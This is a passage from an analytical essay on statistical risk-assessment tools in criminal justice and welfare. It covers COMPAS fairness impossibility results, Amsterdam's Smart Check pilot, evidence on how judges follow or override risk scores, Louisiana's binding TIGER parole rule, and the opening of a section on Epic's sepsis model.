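A tool can meet a standard for one pair of groups and fail it for another. Over two years, 61 per cent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended, but only 48 per cent of the women. A court that wants a score to mean the same for both sexes may therefore have to calculate it differently for men and women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Removing race from the inputs does not remove its influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most tools use age, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants.

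The result can also depend on how long researchers follow people. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reanalysed the COMPAS data and found no racial difference in reoffending within each risk group over short periods. After about nine months, a difference appeared in the low-risk group. ProPublica's counts suggest that the rate was higher for Black defendants, since 35 per cent of unflagged Black defendants had a new arrest within two years, compared with 29 per cent of unflagged white defendants. The 2025 study suggests that housing, jobs and social support, which the score may not fully reflect, could explain the difference. A score could therefore be fair by this standard for a bail decision covering a few months, but less fair for a sentence covering years.

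### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, no tool can have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across them unless it never flags anyone wrongly. The proof is simple arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and PPV (the positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

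In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags p × TPR × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
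|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in each group, and it catches the same share of true cases. But people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. A court could lower that group's false positive rate to 17 per cent and keep its flags as reliable as before, but the tool would then catch only 26 per cent of the group's true cases.

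Much of the gap that ProPublica found follows from the difference in base rates. Even if COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones, Black defendants' higher rate of new arrests would have given them a false positive rate of 38 per cent, compared with the actual 45 per cent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. They required that scores be calibrated in each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without the outcome also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

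The reason is short. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If people with the outcome score a on average and people without it score b, then

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p.

If a and b are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of p. That is possible only when a is 1 and b is 0, which means everyone with the outcome scores 100 per cent and everyone without it scores zero. Approximate fairness does not help much, because a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

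The theorems show that a court has to choose between standards, and leave open which one it should choose.

### Equal errors or one threshold

The case for equalising error rates rests on the harm that false positives do to people. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone above the threshold a harsher penalty. If that penalty were an extra 30 days in jail, the Broward County rates would mean that, among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 13 extra days and white defendants 7. Their later conduct would not explain the difference.

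The usual way to equalise the rates is to set a different threshold for each race, for example by detaining white defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants who score above 6. A court would then detain one of two people with the same estimated risk and release the other because of race. The public would also be less safe. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated by how much, using their own model, fitted to arrests for violent crime in Broward County. Every rule they compared detained 30 per cent of defendants, and the table compares three of these rules with a single threshold for everyone.

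| Fairness rule | Rise in violent crime | Detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the same share of each race | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Detain the same share of each race among people with similar numbers of convictions | 4% | 10% |

A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard of risk and prevents as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detainees. The court would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants under this threshold. Among those who would not have committed a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants.

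Such gaps can remain even when groups have the same average risk. If one group has more people at both extremes of risk, more of its members will be above a high threshold. False positive rates therefore depend partly on how risk is spread within a group, so they are a poor test of whether a court applied the same standard to everyone.

A single threshold is only as fair as the scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of an official who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20 per cent of each race reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30 per cent. He uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20 per cent. Although his scores are perfectly calibrated, he detains only Black defendants. A vendor could accidentally produce a milder version of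 this by collecting worse data on one group.

A more common problem is that the model predicts a different outcome from the one decision-makers care about, such as arrest instead of crime. Where police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, a single threshold for the risk of arrest flags Black people at a lower risk of crime than white people.

### Repairing the data

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that if arrests exaggerate the risk posed by Black people, a model that departs from the arrest record may predict crime better even though it predicts arrests less well. They adjusted a model trained on the COMPAS data until it rated Black people and everyone else high risk at nearly the same rate. Its measured accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black people and 5 per cent for others. They think this loss is mostly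 an artefact of biased records.

They may be right, but they cannot show it with their data. Rating both groups high risk equally often is the right correction if they offend at about the same rate. They acknowledge that no reliable data on offending exist, so nobody can tell whether it corrects too much or too little.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that a standard model was 81 per cent accurate for Black people and 89 per cent accurate for others. The dataset did not record who reoffended, and the model appears to have been predicting COMPAS's own rating. If so, the figures measure how well a model can copy COMPAS, not how well COMPAS predicts arrest. ProPublica compared COMPAS ratings with later arrests and found almost no racial difference in how well COMPAS ranked people. COMPAS's risk categories put 62.5 per cent of pairs of white defendants in the right order, and 62.3 per cent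 of pairs of Black defendants.

The finding that models amplify bias also needs careful interpretation. Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high rating in the data, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. Some amplification is normal when a model is trained to predict yes-or-no labels. If 60 of 100 people with similar records have a high rating, the most accurate prediction is "high" for all 100. An agency that trains a model on its staff's past decisions could exaggerate the staff's bias in this way.

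Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research by Black and others (2024) arguing that many different models usually predict about equally well, so a developer can often find one with smaller disparities without losing accuracy. This search can reduce avoidable disparities, but it cannot remove the conflict that Chouldechova proved.

### Rejecting risk assessment

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) disputes two assumptions made by supporters of these tools, that they replace biased discretion with objective predictions and that they will reduce imprisonment. Green thinks the debate over fairness measures should start with these assumptions. Officials still decide what counts as risk, how to record a defendant's answers, where to set thresholds and how to respond to a score. In some tools, the highest risk category corresponds to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8 per cent. Officials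 can also change a threshold later. After several defendants released on gun charges in New Jersey were arrested again, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their score.

Green reads the impossibility results as a conflict between formal equality, which applies the same rule to everyone, and substantive equality, which aims at fair outcomes given that discrimination has already affected people's records and circumstances. If past injustice has produced different base rates, a rule that ignores race will reproduce the difference. Green concludes that reformers should work to reduce imprisonment instead of perfecting the rule, and judges reforms by a standard taken from the movement to abolish prisons.

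The main difficulty is that as long as the law allows detention before trial, somebody has to choose whom to detain, and a judge without a score may use the same criminal record less consistently. Risk tools also do not always increase detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment in Virginia in which randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted guidelines based on a risk tool, and their defendants were nearly twice as likely to be released. This result is consistent with Green's argument that tools do not *guarantee* less imprisonment, but that argument is not enough reason to reject them everywhere. Someone who does not share the aim of abolition could accept most of the criticism and still prefer a tool with a high threshold for detention.

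### The disparity in unaided decisions

Under each of these positions, a model should be compared with what people do without it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem also applies to human decision-makers. If two groups have different base rates and a judge's decisions to detain are equally well founded for both, the judge's error rates will also differ. Unequal error rates alone therefore do not show that a model is less fair than the judge it would advise.

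Selective labels make a judge's errors harder to measure than a model's. Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) developed a statistical method for estimating the error rates of both judges and risk tools by race in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*. In the New York simulation, the model could improve on the judges' decisions while also reducing racial disparities, which suggests that accurate prediction did not require all of the disparity in those decisions.

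Courts do not use that model, so an agency would still have to measure its own staff and its own model by the same standard. Few agencies do this, but Amsterdam has done it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more equally. The national childcare benefits affair, in which the government wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had made officials especially careful.

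The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions Amsterdam took. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, age, nationality and postcode. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

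The city chose to define fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all the people in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures for the first model come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
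| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged people | 40% | 33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but its flags were less reliable for Dutch applicants by the last. This is the same conflict as in Broward County. It arises here because caseworkers had judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to need investigation.

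The city then tested the model on recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. When the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applicants whose applications had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign background and error, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the gap in the reliability of the flags grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants.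 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The first model had been biased in the opposite direction. The corrected model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced their screening entirely, so the city could not compare the two on the same cases.

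Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess flagging, but not the new bias. Chance may also have contributed to the reversal. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, a gap of 22 per cent would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

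The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city had spent roughly €500,000. Another Dutch municipality stopped developing an improved model for rechecking benefits because it could not rule out that facts such as language skills were proxies for origin, according to the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients*.

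Stopping was reasonable, because a model that leads to more investigations without finding errors more reliably is of little use, regardless of its bias. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who had shown bias against women and Dutch people in its own test, and it made no comparable effort to correct that bias. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times.

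## How judges use risk scores and what changes

Amsterdam built Smart Check to take over a screening task from caseworkers. Courts, by contrast, almost always leave the decision with a judge, so a risk score can reduce crime or detention only if it changes what the judge does. The fourth premise of the case for adoption is that the gain in accuracy persists when real institutions use the models. In court, whether it persists depends on when judges follow a score and when they override it.

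Judges could rely on risk scores too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information should override it. A judge with this bias might detain a defendant with a high score even after learning that it was based on someone else's criminal record. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model's advice after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. A judge might distrust low scores for years after one low-scoring defendant commits a robbery.

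Counting overrides is not enough to establish why judges follow or reject a model's recommendations. A judge who overrides 30 per cent of them may dislike the model, know something that is not in the records, or want to release more people than the local matrix allows. A judge who never overrides may be deferring to the model or may agree with it.

### Whether people and models do better together

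Many advocates of decision support hope for complementarity, meaning that a person and a model together decide better than either alone. The model would make decisions more consistent, and the judge would add facts that the database lacks.

In two experiments by Cabrera and others, people saw the answers of a model that was right 73 per cent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the model. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the model. The model made people more accurate in both tasks, but on the reviews they were still less accurate than the model alone.

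*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing differences in standard deviations so that unlike tests could be compared. On average, people with a model did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, when the task was to choose between fixed options, as a bail judge does.

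The result depended heavily on whether people or the model did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the model did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust advice about it.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies and checking small samples of the agents' work by hand. The update covers only generative AI, such as language models, and has 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 2024 analysis found the same pattern and is closer to the tools in most courts, because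 the update leaves out simple predictive models.

If a score predicts better than judges do, these experiments suggest that judges who use it will improve but still predict worse than the score alone. This is awkward for anyone whose reason for giving judges the score is its accuracy. A court might accept the lost accuracy because it wants a judge for other reasons, such as accountability.

Feedback on true outcomes might reduce the loss, but bail judges rarely get it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies in the 2024 analysis, found tentative evidence of better results when participants received this feedback. Explanations from the model were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not.

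### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real courtrooms ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from June 2017 to December 2019. When someone came before the court after an arrest, the trial randomly assigned whether the judge received the PSA printout. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

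They define a correct decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone the police then arrest again. The problem of selective labels arises again here, because the court's records contain every false negative but do not show which of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble.

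Random assignment solves it for one comparison. Suppose chance puts 1,000 defendants in each group, with these results:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 225 |

Let H be the number of defendants in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows H, but because chance formed the groups, it is the same in both apart from random variation. Everyone counted in H either got a signature bond, and appears in the first row, or got cash bail, and is a false positive. The false positives are therefore H − 600 without the score and H − 620 with it. The difference is

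(H − 620) − (H − 600) = −20.

The change in false positives doesn't depend on H. If H is 700, the score cuts false positives from 100 to 80, and if H is 800, it cuts them from 200 to 180, so there are 20 fewer either way. The score also adds five false negatives, so it prevents a net 15 errors per 1,000 cases. Researchers can therefore use the trial to measure how much the score changes the judge's number of errors without knowing how many errors the judge makes.

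The argument also requires that the printout affect defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case not affect decisions in others. The first condition would fail if a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour.

In the trial, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score made no detectable difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors, either overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants separately. The decisions went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Providing the PSA printout raised agreement with its recommendations by only about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

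### The score or a language model alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA alone had decided each case. Judges made every decision in the trial, so where a judge required cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that are consistent with the data.

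Using the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions, with generally no significant difference in false negatives. The researchers conclude that replacing the judge would make decisions worse, but that conclusion depends on how a court weighs the two errors. The judge is clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and the PSA is not clearly better at any ratio they tested. A court that considers a new arrest three times as bad as a needless cash bail therefore could not use this trial to choose between the judge and the PSA.

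They ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model, giving it the nine PSA factors for each defendant and asking it to recommend cash bail or release. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions, with many more false positives. This is a reason to be wary of asking a general-purpose model for a bail decision, but it doesn't measure what language models can do, because much stronger ones now exist and nobody had fitted this one to outcomes in Dane County.

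Finally, the researchers looked for the kinds of cases where the printout would help. It seemed useful only when both scales were fairly high and the violence flag was present. Even the best rule for when to provide it reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial covered one county and one tool, and perhaps very few decision-makers. The 2025 article describes "the same human judge" deciding with and without the score, while the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. If one or two people made most of the decisions, the result may reflect their habits more than those of judges in general. Someone who saw the printout in half of all cases could also learn what the PSA tends to recommend and apply it in the other half, which would hide part of the PSA's effect.

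The 2025 analysis uses interim data from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases and presents the results as an illustration of the method. With fewer than 2,000 cases, it cannot rule out a change of a few percentage points in the error rate. It also measures errors only by what defendants would do on a signature bond, so it cannot show whether cash bail would have prevented a new arrest.

Judicial officers in the county could see the PSA in every assessed case from January 2020, according to a 2023 presentation by the research organisation MDRC. The Community Justice Council did not hear the trial's results until January 2024.

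### Effects that fade

Other studies compare decisions before and after courts began using a tool. They cover more places than the trial, but other things may have changed at the same time.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, examined more than a million criminal cases there in a 2018 study. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but releases rose only slightly, and the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. Regions responded differently. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote Stevenson's finding that a gap in pretrial detention between regions shrank and then reversed.

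A large county in Texas introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases from just before and just after the change, when little else could have differed. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent. Neither effect lasted more than two months, so the policy would have looked successful in an evaluation that stopped after six weeks. Violent crime before trial did not increase, although non-violent crime showed some signs of increasing.

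From 2003, Virginia used a risk assessment tool in sentencing that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges changed their sentences at first but relied on the tool less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges gave young, married and employed defendants more lenient sentences than the tool implied, and gave Black defendants longer ones.

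Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. Racial disparities might have grown slightly. The largest change would have been a rise in the imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges consider it a reason for mercy. They may be departing from the tool deliberately in these cases, and if so, better information about risk would not change their decisions.

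Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* gives a more favourable account of sentencing recommendations. Defendants recommended for an alternative punishment served nearly a month less in jail on average. About 14 per cent of them reoffended when the judge agreed, compared with about 26 per cent when the judge jailed them anyway. Yi-Jen Ho, the lead author, concludes that the tool identifies people who can safely avoid jail. But the higher rate among those jailed might also mean that judges correctly recognised some of them as riskier than their scores suggested, or that jail made them more likely to reoffend, and the two percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

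Some tools have no effect even at first. A 2010 law required Pennsylvania to develop a risk assessment for sentencing, and the state spent about a decade on it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges there resisted the tool, cites the sentencing commission's own finding that it had no effect on sentences.

The study also notes two possible side effects, extra work for probation staff and longer detention before trial.

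Taken together, such studies suggest modest effects at best. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If 30 per cent of defendants would have gone to jail without the tool, about 21 per cent would with it. The drop is sizeable, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people.

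In Virginia, judges relied on risk scores less as the scores became routine. This is evidence against the common fear that judges are prone to automation bias, which should have made their reliance grow. Automation bias may still occur elsewhere in a courthouse, since the pretrial office in Dane County simply applied the supervision level on the printout.

### A tool that lawyers left unused

*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and a test showed that the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

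Interviews suggested several reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change their routines for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted a model that lacked information they had, even though its predictions were better than their own. Ethical questions about the model's design also reduced trust.

The second reason resembles algorithm aversion, but aversion in the strict sense comes from seeing a model err, and most of these lawyers had hardly used the software. They were making the broken-leg argument, that a model can miss a rare fact that should change its prediction, before anyone had checked how often such facts occurred.

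### How often judges comply

Judges vary widely in how often they follow a tool's recommendations, even in the same system. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, looked at cases in which a tool recommended release. Fifteen per cent of judges followed the recommendation less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped to predict compliance, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

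Judges who followed the risk scores' recommendations more often released over three times as many defendants as judges who followed them less, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where compliance was higher. Anwar and colleagues infer that the stricter judges could release more people without endangering the public. This inference holds if the two groups of judges received similar defendants.

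New York City has a tool that predicts only whether a defendant will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The table shows how often the tool recommended release without conditions and how often judges followed that recommendation.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judge granted it when recommended |
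|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

Judges gave great weight to the severity of the charge, although a violent felony charge does not predict missed hearings. Their decisions also varied by borough, with judges in the Bronx following 72 per cent of release recommendations for non-violent felonies, compared with 39 to 43 per cent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In Queens, the rate for violent felonies fell from 38 to 27 per cent in two years.

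Both reports found that judges gave extra weight to facts that the tool had already counted. In New York, a past conviction or the lack of a stable address lowers a defendant's score. If the tool recommends release despite those facts, a judge who refuses release because of them is counting them twice.

Double counting can turn similar recommendations into unequal decisions. The New York tool recommended release for 87 per cent of Black defendants and 85 per cent of white defendants. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges granted release to 26 per cent of Black defendants and 43 per cent of white defendants. After the researchers adjusted for charges, criminal history and other recorded differences, the gap fell from 17 to 9 percentage points. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and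 Chen, 2021) cites several earlier studies in which risk assessments widened racial disparities in detention, partly because judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than similar white ones.

Goh and colleagues recommend training judges in the evidence behind the tool. Training would help if judges misunderstand the tool, but the study cannot show whether they looked at the recommendation at all. The high agreement on misdemeanours may be a coincidence, as most of the agreement in Dane County seems to have been. New York law also requires judges to consider factors that the tool leaves out, so some departures may reflect the law rather than a mistake.

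### Whether overrides improve decisions

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied who was right when judge and model disagreed, which the compliance figures do not show. Their data came from a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk assessment for many years. To separate a judge's leniency from the judge's skill, they compared each judge with the model at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the model releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the model only to release more people will match it on this test. Misconduct among the people released will be lower than under the model if the judge's overrides reflect better predictions, and higher if they reflect worse ones.

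The test requires outcomes for people whom the judge detained but the model would have released. The researchers estimated these missing outcomes from other judges' cases, as in the New York simulation. The results were similar when they estimated them using weaker assumptions.

Judges' overrides of the model raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. About six of the 62 judges (10 per cent) did better than the model, and the other 90 per cent did worse. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

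The successful judges resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They were not especially lenient or strict. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as other judges but differed in how they used unrecorded ones. In a survey, the successful judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

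The less successful judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges became more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did at least as well as the score. The two studies concern different tools, judges and measures of error, and both are consistent with the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that whether combining a person with a model improves predictions depends on which predicts better alone. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge. A court could in principle let only its best judges depart from the model, but it would first need enough cases to identify them, and it would have to explain to defendants why some judges had less discretion than others.

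### Changing the cost of a mistake

A recommendation can influence a judge without improving the judge's prediction. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. The risk predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can point out that the official tool recommended release if a released defendant commits a crime.

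*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. Judges faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, and a high score gave them a respectable reason for a cautious decision. If a judge cites a score only when it supports a decision already made, the score adds authority to the decision without informing it.

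Scores may also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen point out that a judge deciding bail first estimates the risk, then weighs it against other things, such as the harm of detention. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate and doesn't affect the weighing. Suppose a judge detains half of the defendants she puts at 40 per cent risk. Scores might lead her to revise one defendant's risk to 30 per cent, which is the intended effect. But they might also lead her to detain 60 per cent of the defendants she still puts at 40 per cent, which would change her policy without anyone having decided to.

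To test this, Green and Chen recruited 2,140 members of the public online and asked them to decide either bail cases or applications for government home improvement loans. They compared decisions made with and without a risk score when people perceived the same level of risk. In the bail cases, the score made people's predictions more accurate, but it also made their decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. Because estimated risk differed by race, this increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, the score made people more cautious at every level of risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent.

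The participants were not officials, and the effect on bail was small. But an earlier experiment with 340 judges, which Green and Chen describe, gives some reason to expect similar changes in court. In a simulated sentencing decision, seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment could not show whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

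### When the score binds

If judges ignore good advice, a legislature can make the score binding. Louisiana did this for parole with a law that took effect in 2024. Only prisoners whom a tool called TIGER rated as low risk could ask the parole board for release. In 2025, Richard Webster reported for ProPublica and Verite News on Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old prisoner who was nearly blind and in a wheelchair. Alexander had taken classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, officials told him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

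Developers designed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to help prison staff choose classes and counselling for each prisoner. It relies on facts from before prison, such as criminal record and age at first arrest, so nothing Alexander did in prison could improve his rating. When staff used TIGER for its original purpose, a wrong rating might only put a prisoner in an unsuitable class, but under the new law the same error ended any chance of parole.

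The rule allows the board to be stricter than the score but not more lenient. The board may still refuse parole to someone with a low rating, but it may not hear the case of someone with a moderate one. If 100 prisoners have a moderate rating and 40 of them would reoffend after release, the rule excludes all 100, and the board cannot correct the 60 false positives.

A binding score removes the problems that weakened the tools in Texas and Virginia, because its effect cannot fade and officials cannot apply it selectively. The evidence from the mid-Atlantic city even suggests that a binding score would predict better than most judges' overrides. But that evidence concerns a particular bail model at the judges' existing release rates, so it does not support a rule that also lowers the number of releases, or a tool built for choosing classes. A binding rule also fixes the threshold for everyone,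 so legislators who adopt such a rule are deciding how many people who would not have reoffended to keep in prison.

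## Prediction models in hospitals and health insurance

The value of a prediction model is easier to demonstrate in medicine than in the courts. Hospitals often learn the outcome whatever anyone decided, because a patient whom a doctor judges to be safe still recovers or falls ill. A court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Randomised trials are also normal practice in medicine. Doctors and patients usually want the same thing, whereas a judge has to weigh a defendant's freedom against other people's safety. Health insurance lacks this last advantage, because an insurer can save money by refusing care that a patient needs.

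### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients without sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that regularly recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

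Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 6.6 per cent of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63, much lower than Epic's own figure. The model flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83 per cent of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity).

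At these rates, 66 patients in every 1,000 stays have sepsis. The model flags 22 of them and misses 44. It also flags 17 per cent of the 934 patients without sepsis, or 159 people, so staff have to check 181 patients to find 22 cases, about eight for each. Doctors gave all but about five of those 22 patients antibiotics promptly without the model's help. Staff would therefore have to check 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have speeded up.

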